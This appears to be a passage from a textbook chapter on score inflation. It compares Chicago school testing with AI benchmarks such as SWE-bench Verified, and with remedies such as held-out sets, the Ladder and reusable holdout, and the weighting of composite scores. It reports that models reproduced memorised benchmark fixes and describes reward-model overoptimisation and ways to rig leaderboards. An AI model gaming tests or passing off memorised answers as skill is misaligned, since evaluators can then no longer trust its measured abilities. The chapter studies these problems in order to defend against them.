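The data are less informative about item overfitting. The city had used the 1998 form twice before, so some teachers could have remembered the questions. But scores also rose on a different form, used in 1993, 1995 and 2000, and remembered answers would not obviously help with fractions more than with word problems. Jacob also cites his work with the economist Steven Levitt, which found that cheating increased substantially under the policy but could explain only a very small part of the gains. Leaked questions were therefore probably not the main cause, though measuring their effect would require a test with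 questions that teachers had never seen.

### Science and social studies

Jacob also examined science and social studies, which did not affect promotion or probation. In grades four and eight, gains in mathematics and reading were roughly two to four times as large as gains in these two subjects. Low-achieving pupils gained less in science and social studies than their higher-achieving classmates, a pattern that didn't appear in mathematics and reading. This suggests that schools moved time away from science and social studies, particularly for pupils at risk of repeating a grade.

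But scores in science and social studies went up. There was crowding-out only if they would have gone up more without the policy. For these subjects, Jacob had just a few years of results from before and after the change. Without the policy, science scores might have stayed flat, if they rose only because pupils had become more careful readers, or they might have risen faster, if schools had not moved lessons from science to mathematics. The slower growth shows that the policy's benefits were uneven, but not that science suffered.

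Even a proven loss in science would count as score inflation only if we read the mathematics and reading scores as a sign of how well Chicago educated its pupils overall. Within mathematics, the skills that the Iowa test emphasised less improved slowly or not at all, but Jacob found no clear decline in them. Because IGAP scores kept rising, he thinks there may have been no substantial trade-off between skills.

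### SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a coding benchmark that OpenAI released in August 2024. There is plenty of evidence about leaked questions but little about what the models learned, the reverse of the Chicago case.

The benchmark has 500 problems from 12 public Python projects. Each gives the model a real request to fix or improve the software, and the model has to change the project's code. Hidden tests, taken from the change the project's own developers made, then check whether the requested behaviour works and whether anything else has broken. OpenAI selected the 500 from 1,699 candidates, each reviewed by three software engineers, to remove vague requests and unfair tests.

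In the six months before February 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9%. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) examines whether the remaining failures came from the models or the benchmark. OpenAI decided to stop reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same.

OpenAI audited 138 problems that its o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked any fault they reported. OpenAI found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 35.5% of the audited problems, the tests required one way of writing the solution. In 18.8%, they checked for something that the request didn't mention. For example, one request described a single error in a mathematical function, but the tests covered two other errors that the developers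 had fixed at the same time.

The 59.4% figure applies only to the audited problems, which OpenAI chose because its model found them hard. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500, and the 362 problems outside the audit may contain more. A model that failed all 82 and solved everything else would score 83.6%, less than 3 points above the best score at the time.

OpenAI also looked for leaked answers. It had GPT-5 spend 15 turns on each problem, trying different prompts to draw out what GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash had memorized. For the most serious cases, another model checked that GPT-5 had not given the answer away. All three models could reproduce the developers' fix or exact details of the request for some problems. In one case, Gemini did so when given only the problem's identification number.

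This establishes exposure, but how much item overfitting raised the score remains unknown, because OpenAI didn't report how many problems each model remembered or test the models on fresh problems of the same kind. Its conclusion that recent gains increasingly reflect exposure is plausible.

### How a faulty test rewards a leak

A test that rejects correct solutions should lower scores, but it can also turn a benchmark into a test of memory. In one of the audited problems, the request was to make a diagram tool display extra information about a program's data. The developers' solution included a new function called `get_annotation`, and the hidden tests require a function with that name, which does not appear in the request. A programmer who solves the problem correctly but chooses another name will fail.

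A model trained on a problem's original solution may be able to supply a name that the request leaves out. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. One of them required a setting called `edit_only`, which the request didn't specify. The model's written reasoning mentioned that a later version of the software had such a setting.

Those 31 problems are worth 6.2 points, slightly more than the rise in the best score over the previous six months. We can't subtract those points to find the real improvement, because GPT-5.2 may have solved some of the problems by lucky guesses, and earlier models may have solved some of the same ones from memory.

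This effect can reverse a ranking. Suppose a benchmark has 80 sound problems and 20 faulty ones whose tests require a name that nobody could guess. A model that has never seen the answers solves 72 of the sound problems and none of the faulty ones, so it scores 72%. A weaker model solves only 68 of the sound problems but has memorized the name in 10 of the faulty ones, so it scores 78%. As models improve, they all solve nearly every sound problem, so the remaining score differences come increasingly from the faulty ones, where memorization helps most.

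Both assistants' scores in the example are too low, since the stronger one solves 90% of the sound problems and the weaker one 85%. But if the weaker assistant had moved from 68% to 78% by learning the names, all 10 points would be item overfitting, even though its final score would still be too low.

### What the coding audits leave open

The audit of SWE-bench Verified didn't measure narrowing. Every problem involves changing existing code in one of 12 Python projects, so the score can't show how well a model works in other languages or designs a new program. Passing the tests also doesn't guarantee that a project's maintainers would accept the change, because they have to be able to read the code and build on it.

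The audit didn't measure crowding-out either. OpenAI didn't compare models built under pressure to raise this score with models built without that pressure, so we can't tell from the audit whether competition over SWE-bench Verified held back other abilities.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The same search for leaked answers had found fewer and less serious cases there, and no model had reproduced a complete fix word for word. But in July 2026 OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Pro too. According to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws*, about 30% of the 731 public tasks had faults serious enough to misrepresent a model's performance. Overly strict tests were again among the main problems.

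The earlier figure of 59.4% describes only the hardest problems, so the fairer comparison is between 30% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro and at least 16.4% of SWE-bench Verified. SWE-bench Pro seems to have leaked less, but OpenAI found faults in a larger known share of it. Strict tests mainly make models look weaker than they are while the answers stay unfamiliar, but if the answers spread, models that remember them will start to have an advantage.

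## Held-out items and rotation

New questions would expose a model that had memorised SWE-bench Verified, but they can also leak once developers start working with them. The remedies for item overfitting are all meant to score a system on questions that have influenced neither its training nor its developers' choices. They differ in how they keep the questions new and for how long.

### Five sources of new questions

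A sealed pool is a set of items that its owner never publishes and uses only for final checks. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology tests face recognition software this way. Truong, Wang and colleagues write in *Public AI Benchmarks Are Broken, But Are Private Benchmarks the Answer?* that the agency often keeps the test data secret even after an evaluation ends.

Language models are harder to test in secret. Many run only on their developers' servers, so a tester has to send the developer each question, and the developer can record it. The SEAL leaderboards, run by the data company Scale AI, exclude models whose developers may already have recorded the questions this way. ARC Prize, which runs a series of puzzle benchmarks, has public, semi-private and private sets. The semi-private category makes sense for unpublished questions that have passed through other companies' servers.

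The owner of a benchmark can also write all the items to one specification and publish a random half. Developers use the public half to learn the format, and the private half gives the official score. The gap between a model's scores on the two halves measures item overfitting, apart from chance differences in difficulty. Epoch AI's holdout for FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, allows a similar comparison if a developer has seen the other problems.

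Scheduled replacement limits how long each item stays in use. For example, if the owner retires a quarter of the items every three months, no question stays in use for more than a year. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Design*, another chapter of the textbook on AI evaluation, lists DynaBench, LiveBench and Chatbot Arena as benchmarks that keep adding new questions and disclose them immediately. Leaked questions soon stop being useful, but someone has to keep producing new ones.

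Testers can also use questions that first appeared after a model's training ended. Truong and colleagues mention a 2023 check in which GPT-4 solved 10 of 10 older problems from Codeforces, a programming competition site, and 0 of 10 recent ones. Luck is very unlikely to explain the gap, but the recent problems may have been harder. This method relies on developers to give correct training dates, and the questions stop being new when the next model trains on more recent text.

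Finally, a program can generate items from a template. A template that asks how long a train takes to travel a given distance at a given speed yields 5,000 questions from 100 distances and 50 speeds, but one method solves them all. People also write near-copies. Koretz describes very similar New York items about measuring mass, which pupils could answer by matching "measure" and "mass" in the question with "scale" in the answer. Test designers have a good reason to write such items, because close copies are about equally hard, which keeps scores comparable from year to year.

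The economist Eric Hanushek, whom Koretz quotes, suggested a bank of questions so large that schools could publish it. Studying the bank would amount to learning the subject, because no pupil could memorise 50,000 answers, though a language model might be able to.

### How scores reveal hidden answers

A developer can overfit to questions it never sees, because every score contains a little information about the answers. *The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that uses only the scores. Suppose a competition has 4,000 hidden yes-or-no answers, and a participant submits 500 sets of random guesses. Each set gets about 50% right, and by chance about half of them score slightly higher. The participant keeps these sets and, for each question, submits the answer that most of them gave.

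The combined answers should score about 58%, while choosing the luckiest of the 500 sets would give only about 52.4%. On new questions, either method gets 50%.

Few developers would do this deliberately, but ordinary development uses scores in a similar way. Hardt (2015) explains in a blog post, *The reusable holdout*, that a team may refine its approach after a better score and try something else after a worse one. Once the team changes its model in response to a score, the model depends partly on the hidden questions. Each new version builds on that dependence, so the team can overfit more than it would by choosing the best of several finished versions.

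### The reusable holdout

Writing new questions for every check would prevent this, but it soon gets expensive. *The reusable holdout*, by Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, describes a way to use one secret set many times. The developer can do anything with a practice set of the same kind, while a program called Thresholdout controls access to the secret set.

When the developer asks for a check, the program compares the system's scores on the practice and secret sets. If they differ by less than a threshold, which the program varies slightly at random, it returns the practice score. Otherwise, it returns the secret score with a small random error.

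With a threshold of about 4 points, if a system scores 78% on the practice set and 77% on the secret set, the developer receives the score 78% and learns only that the two scores roughly agree. If a system has overfitted to the practice set and scores 85% there but 77% on the secret set, the developer receives a score close to 77%.

If the secret set is large enough, each answer will very probably be within a chosen distance of the system's true score, however the developer uses the earlier answers. This guarantee covers a limited number of checks. The limit on total checks grows exponentially with the size of the secret set, but the limit on checks in which the scores disagree grows only with the square of its size, so doubling the set allows about four times as many disagreements.

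Dwork and her co-authors tested Thresholdout on random labels, which no system can predict with more than 50% accuracy. An analyst searched 10,000 variables for ones that seemed to predict the labels in both the practice and secret sets, each with 10,000 examples. With 500 variables chosen this way, the measured accuracy on an ordinary secret set was over 63%. Thresholdout prevented this overfitting, although its estimates could still be wrong by up to 4 points, the threshold the team had set.

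*Guilt Free Data Reuse*, an overview by the same team, compares how much data is needed with reuse and with fresh data. If every check needs fresh data, 100 times as many checks require 100 times as much data. A simple method that reuses data and adds random error to every answer still requires more data for those checks, but only about 10 times as much, ignoring some slower-growing factors.

### The Ladder leaderboard

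Blum and Hardt's solution, the Ladder, is designed for competitions and needs no practice set. It publishes a participant's new score only if that score beats their previous best by a set margin, and it rounds the new score to a multiple of the margin. Otherwise, it shows the previous best. With a margin of 1 point and a previous best of 75%, the Ladder shows 75% for a submission that scores 75.6% and 76% for one that scores 76.4%.

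A participant can improve by a full point only about 100 times before reaching 100%, so even thousands of submissions reveal little about the answers. When Blum and Hardt simulated the attack with random guesses, the ordinary leaderboard quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder's error stayed small.

The Ladder guarantees that the displayed score will very probably be close to the true score of the participant's best submission so far. The limit on the error grows very slowly with the number of submissions. Going from 100 submissions to 10,000 can multiply the error of an ordinary leaderboard by 10, but it raises the Ladder's error limit by only about 26%.

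That limit can be very loose for a small test. With 100 submissions and 500 items, Blum and Hardt's formula guarantees with 95% confidence only that the error is below about 42 points, even with the best choice of margin. With 50,000 items, the figure is about 9 points. These limits allow for the worst possible participant, so the usual error should be much smaller, though the theorem doesn't guarantee this.

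Blum and Hardt also tested a version of the Ladder that sets its own margin, using 1,785 submissions from a Kaggle competition. The top ten barely changed. Because there had been little overfitting in that competition, the result shows that the Ladder can rank honest participants well. The evidence that it stops overfitting comes from the simulation. They also suggest that overfitting is sometimes mild without such protection because participants who look only at whether a new version clearly beats their best are already following the Ladder's rule.

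Extra accounts weaken the protection. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) calculates that the number of items has to grow in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds, so ten accounts require about ten times as many items. Private testing can give AI developers a similar advantage. Truong and colleagues cite a report that Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on Chatbot Arena and published only the strongest. If all 27 had been equally good and their errors independent, the highest score would have been about two standard errors too high.

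Both the Ladder and the reusable holdout limit what developers learn from scores. Neither helps if a developer's servers record the questions.

### Putting different tests on one scale

Replacing items makes scores more difficult to compare over time, because the new items may be harder or easier than the old ones. School testing programs usually solve this by linking the old and new tests through anchor items, which appear on both tests and stay secret.

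Suppose a benchmark has 20 anchors and 80 items that change every year. In the first year, an assistant scores 60% on both groups. The following year, its successor scores 66% on the anchors and 58% on the new items. The anchors show an improvement of 6 points, so the new items must be 8 points harder than the old ones. Adding those 8 points puts the successor at 66% on the first year's scale.

| | First year | Second year, secure anchors | Second year, leaked anchors |
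|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the 20 anchors | 60 | 66 | 76 |
| Score on the 80 other items | 60 | 58 | 58 |
| Apparent extra difficulty of the new items | – | 8 | 18 |
| Score on the first year's scale | 60 | 66 | 76 |

Now suppose the successor has memorised about six of the anchors, which raises its anchor score to 76%. The new items then appear to be 18 points harder, so its reported score also becomes 76%. All 10 points of inflation pass into the final score, although 80% of the test was new and secret. If the owner had simply averaged the 100 items, the leak would have added only 2 points.

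The error also persists if the owner replaces the leaked anchors with some of the second year's items, because those items keep their overestimated difficulty. A system that has not seen the leaked items and scores 58% on the new anchors a year later will also get a reported score of 76%, and its developer has no reason to object to the inflated score.

Keeping the anchors secret doesn't fully protect them from coaching. Koretz points out that designers choose anchors to represent the whole test, so coaching for the ordinary items usually helps with the anchors too. On a test linked through anchors, they alone determine the estimated change in average achievement, so inflation can enter that average only through them.

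Anchors also add random error. If the assistant's results correlate at 0.5 with its successor's across anchors, the change measured on 20 anchors has a standard error of about 11 points. Averaging over many systems reduces the error from individual systems, but not the error from an unlucky choice of anchors.

An AI benchmark doesn't need anchors if its owner runs a saved copy of the old system on the new items. In the example, the first assistant would score about 52% on the second year's items, which shows directly that those items are 8 points harder than the first year's.

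### Private questions, public design

Truong and colleagues argue that developers should keep a benchmark's content private and publish its design. The content is the questions, answers, marking rules and method of combining marks into a score. The design covers what the benchmark should measure and the evidence that it does so. Their main model is the SAT, whose owner keeps current questions secret but publishes detailed specifications and studies of how well scores predict university grades.

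The paper compares the SAT with the face recognition test and three AI leaderboards. At one extreme, Stanford's HELM publishes almost everything, so others can repeat its tests, but models can also train on the questions. At the other, SEAL hides its questions, so outsiders can't check its results. Scale AI, which runs SEAL, also sells training data, so its clients may have practised on tasks similar to those in its tests. These cases support the argument that keeping a test private requires people to trust its owner, but the paper doesn't measure how much inflation this privacy prevents.

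Keeping items secret can also hide mistakes in them. OpenAI could find the faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified because it could read them. If a private benchmark rejects correct answers, developers see only that their models failed. An owner can reduce this risk by letting independent reviewers inspect the items and by publishing them after retiring them.

Developers can use even a test's design to prepare for it. If the specification lists short Python bugs, for example, they can practise fixing those. Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook chapter therefore proposes publishing the target and some practice tasks but hiding the real items and the process that generates them. This secrecy is harder to maintain on a live benchmark, because developers learn more about the next batch of items from each batch released.

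### Private benchmarks and saturation

A benchmark is saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 benchmarks and found high or very high saturation in 29. They found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, which appears to challenge the case for keeping benchmarks private. They also found no significant difference between the 14 benchmarks built from templates and the other 46.

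Their saturation index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the margin of error:

Index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

An index near 1 means that the models are practically tied, and the team counts 0.7 or more as high saturation.

The private group contained only 4 benchmarks, against 56 public ones. If 2 of the 4 were saturated, the true rate for private benchmarks could be anywhere from about 7% to 93%, so the study can't rule out a large difference between the two groups. It also compared how saturated the benchmarks were when the team collected the scores, not how quickly each one became saturated.

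The count of 29 depends heavily on how the team estimated the margin of error. To stop very large benchmarks dominating the results, they used the square root of the number of items, so a test of 500 items counts as having about 22. If the first model scores 80% on such a test and the fifth scores 76%, the index is 0.90, which the team classes as very high saturation. With the usual margin of error, it would be about 0.10, which they class as low. When they used the usual margin for all 60 benchmarks, only 18% stayed in the same saturation category, out of five, though the ranking of benchmarks was similar.

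A benchmark's age and number of items were the most consistent predictors of saturation. Of the benchmarks released in the past two years, 43% were saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old, although the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, as we would expect, because they can detect smaller differences between models.

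The saturation index uses only the margin of error and the gap between models' scores, so saturation isn't evidence of inflation. Five models will score about the same whether they have all mastered the task or all memorised the answers. Akhtar and colleagues themselves write that saturation can show real mastery.

Inflation can make a benchmark look less saturated. Suppose five models would each score 80% on a 500-item test without memorisation, giving a saturation index of 1. If one of them memorises enough answers to score 95%, the index falls to about 0.09. Keeping the questions private would have preserved the accurate result, a five-way tie. A sealed pool can therefore prevent memorisation and still become saturated when models master the task.

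### New questions from an old specification

Consider the coding assistant whose score rose from 60 to 80 on fixed items and from 60 to 74 on fresh ones. If the benchmark had used a perfectly sealed pool of equally hard items, the reported gain would have been 14 points instead of 20. The formula for inflation would then lose its first term:

DF − DT = v(DF − DU0) + v(DU0 − DU)

Inflation falls from 13.8 points to 7.8. Narrowing still adds 5.4 points and crowding-out 2.4, because the new items test the same skill as the old ones and still leave out design and review. More secrecy or rotation within the same specification cannot reduce inflation further.

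This assumes that developers behave as before. If memorised answers no longer help, developers may put the effort into more practice with short bugs. Suppose this raises the assistant's score on fresh items to 78, while design and review fall from 50 to 49 instead of rising to 51. Narrowing then contributes 7.8 points and crowding-out 3.6, for total inflation of 11.4 points. The sealed test would correctly show an 18-point gain at fixing bugs, but it would not show its owner the decline in design and review.

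## Wider coverage and lower pressure on each evaluation

Keeping a test secret gives developers no reason to work on anything it doesn't measure. The economic theory of how people divide effort between tasks suggests that testing more of what matters, or attaching less reward to the test, would give them one.

### Two remedies in one example

In the two-skill example, a developer splits a fixed budget between a measured skill and an unmeasured one, and the target is their average. Suppose the developer gives weight p to the score and 1 − p to the target when it decides how to spend the budget. If the measured skill gains x and the other gains y, the developer maximises

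px + (1 − p)(x + y)/2

The best split makes the ratio of x to y equal to (1 + p)/(1 − p).

| Weight on the score (p) | Budget for measured skill | Measured gain | Unmeasured gain | Target gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 10 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 98% | 9.90 | 1.41 | 5.66 | 4.24 |
| 0.5 | 90% | 9.49 | 3.16 | 6.32 | 3.16 |
| 0.25 | 74% | 8.57 | 5.14 | 6.86 | 1.71 |
| 0 | 50% | 7.07 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 |

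The target loses 2.07 points under full pressure, when the weight is 1. Halving the weight to 0.5 recovers 1.32 of those points and lowers the measured gain by only 0.51. Most of the benefit therefore comes well before the weight reaches 0, where the developer ignores the score.

Wider coverage can shift effort exactly as lower pressure does. If p stays at 1 but the second skill counts for a quarter of the score, the developer maximises 0.75x + 0.25y, the same objective as at p = 0.5. It therefore again spends 90% of the budget on the first skill, and the target again gains 6.32. However, the reported score rises by 7.91 instead of 9.49, so inflation is 1.58 instead of 3.16.

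Wider coverage is the better remedy when someone knows how to test the missing skill. Putting less pressure on each evaluation can help even when nobody does, but the developer then needs to give the remaining weight to some other guide to the target, such as expert review or user complaints.

### Sampling the whole target

The most direct way to widen coverage is to list the parts of the target, give each a share, and draw items from all of them. In the earlier study design, short bug fixes made up 40% of programming help, design and review 30%, and explanations, database queries and large codebases 10% each. A test of 200 items in those proportions has 80 bug fixes and 60 design and review tasks. If a developer raises performance only on bug fixes, by 10 points, the test score and performance on the target both rise by 4 points.

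A broad test takes longer, but no single test-taker has to answer all of it. A school system could divide 600 questions into 20 booklets of 30 and give each of 2,000 pupils one booklet at random. Each question would get about 100 answers, so the average score would cover all 600 questions, and a teacher would gain little by drilling any 30 of them. However, individual pupils' scores would be less reliable and harder to compare.

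An AI system can answer all 600 questions, so the constraint is usually money. A company could draw 100 new items a month and cover 1,200 in a year. If its assistant gets about 70% right, each monthly score has a standard error of 4.6 points, compared with 1.3 points for the yearly average. When the company compares two systems, it should give both the same items, because otherwise one may get easier items.

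Topics and formats should also change in ways that developers can't predict. A test needs some format, but Koretz points out that its incidental features often don't have to stay similar over time. In an example from Neal, the pass rate on the regulation section of the American exam for certified public accountants rose from just over 40% in 2005 to over 50% in 2010, while the exam hardly changed. In 2011 the examiners introduced a new computer format without significantly changing the content, and the pass rate fell by more than a tenth.

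Neal's explanation is that preparation companies had become good at teaching the old format. One company advertised that its software experts had copied the new format exactly, and by 2012 the pass rate had partly recovered. This fits Neal's explanation, but the pass rate may also have fallen because well-prepared candidates hurried to sit the exam before it changed, or because some good accountants found the new screens confusing. Koretz accepts that a little coaching can be desirable when a format is so unusual that people can't show what they know. A few public practice tasks in each possible format would give AI systems the same help.

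Broad suites cost more. If an expert has to mark each design task, an evaluator may not be able to afford 60 of them. The evaluator can use 15 instead and still give them 30% of the score, but their contribution to the standard error of the total rises from about 1.9 points to 3.9 (assuming about half the answers are right). That may be acceptable for a yearly review, but not for choosing between two systems 3 points apart.

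A broad average can also hide what changed. NAEP, the federal school test, originally published results question by question, but according to Ho and Polikoff, those reports were unwieldy and made progress over time hard to measure. An evaluator can avoid both problems by publishing the total and a score for each part, so that buyers who only need bug fixes can ignore the other scores.

### When to announce what the test will cover

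Unpredictable coverage doesn't always lead people to learn more. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares testing to deterring speeding. Drivers slow down only where they know the police are. If they don't know, they may slow down everywhere, or decide that the risk of a fine is too small to matter.

As a simplified example, suppose a course has 100 topics, the test covers 20, and a pupil earns a reward worth 10 units of effort for each tested topic they know. If the teacher announces the 20 topics, the pupil learns them as long as each takes less than 10 units of effort. If the teacher keeps them secret, each of the 100 topics has a one-in-five chance of appearing, so learning it earns 2 units on average. A pupil who needs 1 unit of effort per topic then learns all 100. A pupil who needs 5 units per topic learns none, though they would have learned 20 if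 the teacher had announced them.

Lazear concludes that incentives should be concentrated for people who find learning hard, by telling them exactly what the test requires. A vaguer standard works better for more able pupils. By the same reasoning, an unpredictable test suits a well-funded AI laboratory, while a small team building its first medical model may do more useful work with a published list of topics.

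The two remedies can therefore conflict. If the reward in the example rises from 10 to 30, learning a hidden topic earns 6 on average, and even the pupil with a cost of 5 learns all 100. If the reward falls to 4, that pupil learns nothing under either rule. An evaluator who makes a test unpredictable and also lowers its stakes could reduce effort on everything, unless people have other reasons to learn.

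### Developers who learn the evaluator's habits

In *Strategic Evaluation*, Truong, Wang and colleagues study a similar choice for AI benchmarks. In their model, an evaluator wants a system that performs well on all the tasks society needs, but knows only some of those tasks. The evaluator announces how it will choose and score tasks, and a developer then builds a system to maximize its expected score.

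Publishing a fixed set of tasks provably can't guarantee the best result if the set leaves anything out, because society may have needs for which the developer would build the wrong system. This result concerns the worst case, and a published set may still work well when the skills it tests are closely related to those it omits.

If the evaluator instead draws one hidden task at random, the developer prepares for every task it thinks might appear. These can include tasks the evaluator has never thought of, as long as the developer doesn't know they are missing. The benefit depends entirely on the developer's beliefs, so a developer who knows that a benchmark has only short Python bugs will not work on design, however randomly the evaluator draws them.

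The paper bounds the loss at 4B × TV. B is the largest possible difference between two systems' scores on any task. TV, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between society's weights and the probabilities the developer expects. Suppose bug fixes are 40% of what society needs, but the developer expects them to be tested 50% of the time. TV is then 0.1, and if systems can differ by up to 50 points on a task, the loss is at most 20 points. Since the loss can never exceed B, the bound is useless once TV reaches 0.25.

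Developers also learn from hidden tasks each time an evaluator uses them. A developer who sees which tasks appear on a monthly leaderboard gradually learns what the evaluator tends to test, and can specialise in it without knowing any future question. If the developer starts with accurate beliefs about society's needs and has seen m tasks from a universe of N, the loss is at most 4B × m/(m + N). When N is 400, this bound stops being informative after the developer has seen about 133 tasks. That takes 33 months if each round reveals 4 tasks, but only about 4 months if each reveals 32.

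Revealing fewer tasks makes each score noisier. If a system's scores on different tasks have a standard deviation of 20 points, the standard error is 20 points for its score on one random task and about 5 points for its average over 16. A leaderboard based on single tasks would keep future tasks uncertain, but its rankings would be close to random.

Evaluators can reduce the loss from specialisation by continually correcting what they test. Truong and colleagues suggest using reports of failures in real use and reviews of which languages or types of reasoning the tests neglect. In a simulation based on the results of 48 AI systems on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the evaluator initially tested only four of eight underlying skills. The loss grew over 200 rounds without correction, but rose at first and then fell when the evaluator corrected its tests. Faster correction reduced the loss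 further.

This is good evidence that rotation within an old specification doesn't solve the problem. It is weaker evidence of how large the problem is, because the simulation assumes crowding-out by giving the developer a fixed capacity, so it can improve one skill only at the expense of others. The correction may also be slow in practice. The paper reports that HELM, Stanford's public evaluation suite, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years, while researchers elsewhere produced hundreds a year.

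### How hard a composite is to rig

Evaluators usually combine the results of a broad suite into one score, and developers then target that score too. The way the results are combined partly determines how broadly a developer's model must do well to win.

Suppose a benchmark averages scores on ten tasks, and one system averages 70% while the leader averages 74%. The trailing system needs 40 more points in total to catch up. If it scores 60% on one task, its developer can close the gap by training on that task's answers until it scores 100%. A mean win rate instead averages, across tasks, the share of systems that a given system matches or beats. Under this measure, a huge gain on one task counts no more than beating every other system on that task by one point.

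*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many tasks a developer would have to train on to move a system to first place. It does this for each of 22 systems on the 57 subjects of MMLU and 4,507 systems on the 24 reasoning tasks of BIG-Bench Hard. The calculation assumes that training on a task raises the score on that task to 100% and changes nothing else. The table gives the median number of tasks needed and the share of systems that could win with five tasks or fewer.

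| How results are combined | MMLU, tasks needed | BIG-Bench Hard, tasks needed | MMLU, could win with five | BIG-Bench Hard, could win with five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 16 (28%) | 13 (54%) | 14% | 0.98% |
| Median score | 23 (40%) | 12 (50%) | 9% | 1.04% |
| Pairwise majority | 29 (51%) | 12 (50%) | 5% | 0.33% |
| Mean win rate | 44.5 (78%) | 22 (92%) | 5% | 0.49% |

(Under pairwise majority, the winner has to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks.)

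The typical system would have to train on far more tasks to win under a mean win rate. But the typical system is a long way from first place, and the developers most tempted to rig a ranking are those already near the top. On BIG-Bench Hard, slightly fewer systems could win by training on five tasks under pairwise majority than under mean win rate, although the two estimates' uncertainty ranges overlap. Both rules are harder to exploit than the average, but the study doesn't establish which is best among serious contenders.

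The paper also compares rigging a benchmark to bribing voters, with tasks as the voters. It proves that finding the set of tasks that would rig the benchmark with the least effort is NP-hard under mean win rate, meaning that no known method is fast in every case. This difficulty offers little practical protection, since Gordienko and colleagues solved the problem exactly for both benchmarks with ordinary software.

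Mean win rate has a disadvantage too, because a system's score can change when someone adds or removes a competitor, even if the system stays the same. HELM used this rule at first but adopted average scores for a newer leaderboard in 2025, partly for this reason. No rule for combining results makes up for missing abilities. A developer who trained a system on the answers to all 24 reasoning tasks would win under every rule, even if the system reasoned no better than before.

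Making the composite score a target is harmless to the extent that the score represents all the work people want well, because the easiest way to raise it is then to do that work. The remaining danger comes from whatever the composite leaves out, which an evaluator can keep checking with audit items that don't count towards the total.

### How much each item should count

Most benchmarks count every item equally. Haupt and colleagues use their multitask model to work out better weights, taking into account that a laboratory will respond to them. For a single item, the best weight is

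v = xw / (x + rs)

In this formula, w is the value to society of better performance, x is how easily effort improves it, s is the variance of the result, and r is how much the laboratory dislikes risk. Suppose w and r are both 1. If x is 2 and the result is predictable (s = 0), the best weight is 1. If s rises to 2, the best weight falls to 0.5, because a cautious laboratory needs a larger expected reward to accept the risk. If x is 8 and s is still 2, the best weight is 0.8.

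With many items, w becomes a list of values and v a list of weights, given by v = (M + rΣ)⁻¹Mw, where M records how investments improve items together and Σ records the noise. Without noise, the best weight for each item is its value, however easy or hard it is to improve. How easily an item improves matters only because noise discourages investment. An evaluator who reduces noise by averaging more runs can therefore more fully reward valuable abilities that are hard to improve.

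Haupt and colleagues then audited OLMES, a standard collection of multiple-choice benchmarks that includes MMLU and HellaSwag. To estimate value, they used a survey in which 1,500 workers rated how much they wanted AI to take over particular tasks and how much human involvement they wanted to keep. A language model linked each benchmark item to types of work. Only 6% of the links, weighted by importance, went to types of work where workers welcomed both automation and assistance. In the sample they compared, each of the 52 mathematics items scored lower on both measures of workers' wishes than at least one general-knowledge item.

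Their improvability estimates are the comparisons of training methods described earlier. To measure noise, they compared eight training runs of a 410-million-parameter model that differed only in their random starting conditions. Even after adjusting for difficulty, HellaSwag was about three times as noisy as MMLU. A laboratory that improves its training could therefore see less of the benefit in its HellaSwag score.

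The audit helps identify items worth reviewing, but it doesn't justify removing mathematics from benchmarks. As Haupt and colleagues acknowledge, workers' preferences leave out those of students, scientists and customers. The paper also uses models far smaller than the leading ones, and it estimates the three quantities separately without calculating a final set of weights. Weighting can't account for an ability that no item tests, so better weighting complements wider coverage but can't replace it.

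### Ways to lower the pressure

Developers can reduce the pressure on an evaluation without changing the test. They can base fewer decisions on each score, for example by consulting it once a month instead of after every training run. They can give it less weight in decisions about releases and pay, or stop optimising while the score could still rise. They can keep some evaluations for monitoring only, and hide the results from the people who train the system.

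Making fewer decisions also reduces the real gain. In the earlier example of 20 candidate versions, choosing the best bug fixer gave up about 2.6 points of reviewing compared with choosing on both skills. With only 5 candidates, the loss would be about 1.6 points, but the real gain in bug fixing would also fall, from 3.7 points to 2.3. If the team can measure reviewing, building all 20 candidates and choosing on both skills works better. Limiting the number of decisions makes most sense when the other skill is too expensive to measure each time.

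Giving a score less weight may also reduce the incentive to make real progress. In the two-skill example, the target gains 5 points under full pressure and 6.32 at p = 0.5. Because gains grow with the square root of the budget, a developer at p = 0.5 could lose up to 37.5% of its budget and still improve the target at least as much as under full pressure. If making the leaderboard less prominent cut investment by half, customers would be better off with the distorted leaderboard under full pressure.

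The case for lower pressure is also weaker if the two skills share foundations. In the earlier example with k = 0.8, even a developer who cared only about the target would spend everything on the measured skill. Lower pressure would therefore bring no benefit, and it would do harm if it reduced investment.

### When to stop optimising

Experiments with reward models show that a target can rise and then fall as optimisation continues. A reward model learns from people's choices between answers, and developers then train a chatbot to produce answers that it scores highly. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human judges. They trained smaller reward models on its choices and optimised against those. The gold score rose at first but eventually declined.

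For reinforcement learning, the gain in the gold score followed the curve

R = d(α − β log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence between the original and the trained model, and α and β depend on the reward model. If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gain peaks at 1.36 when the divergence is about 7.4. By a divergence of about 55, the entire gain has disappeared.

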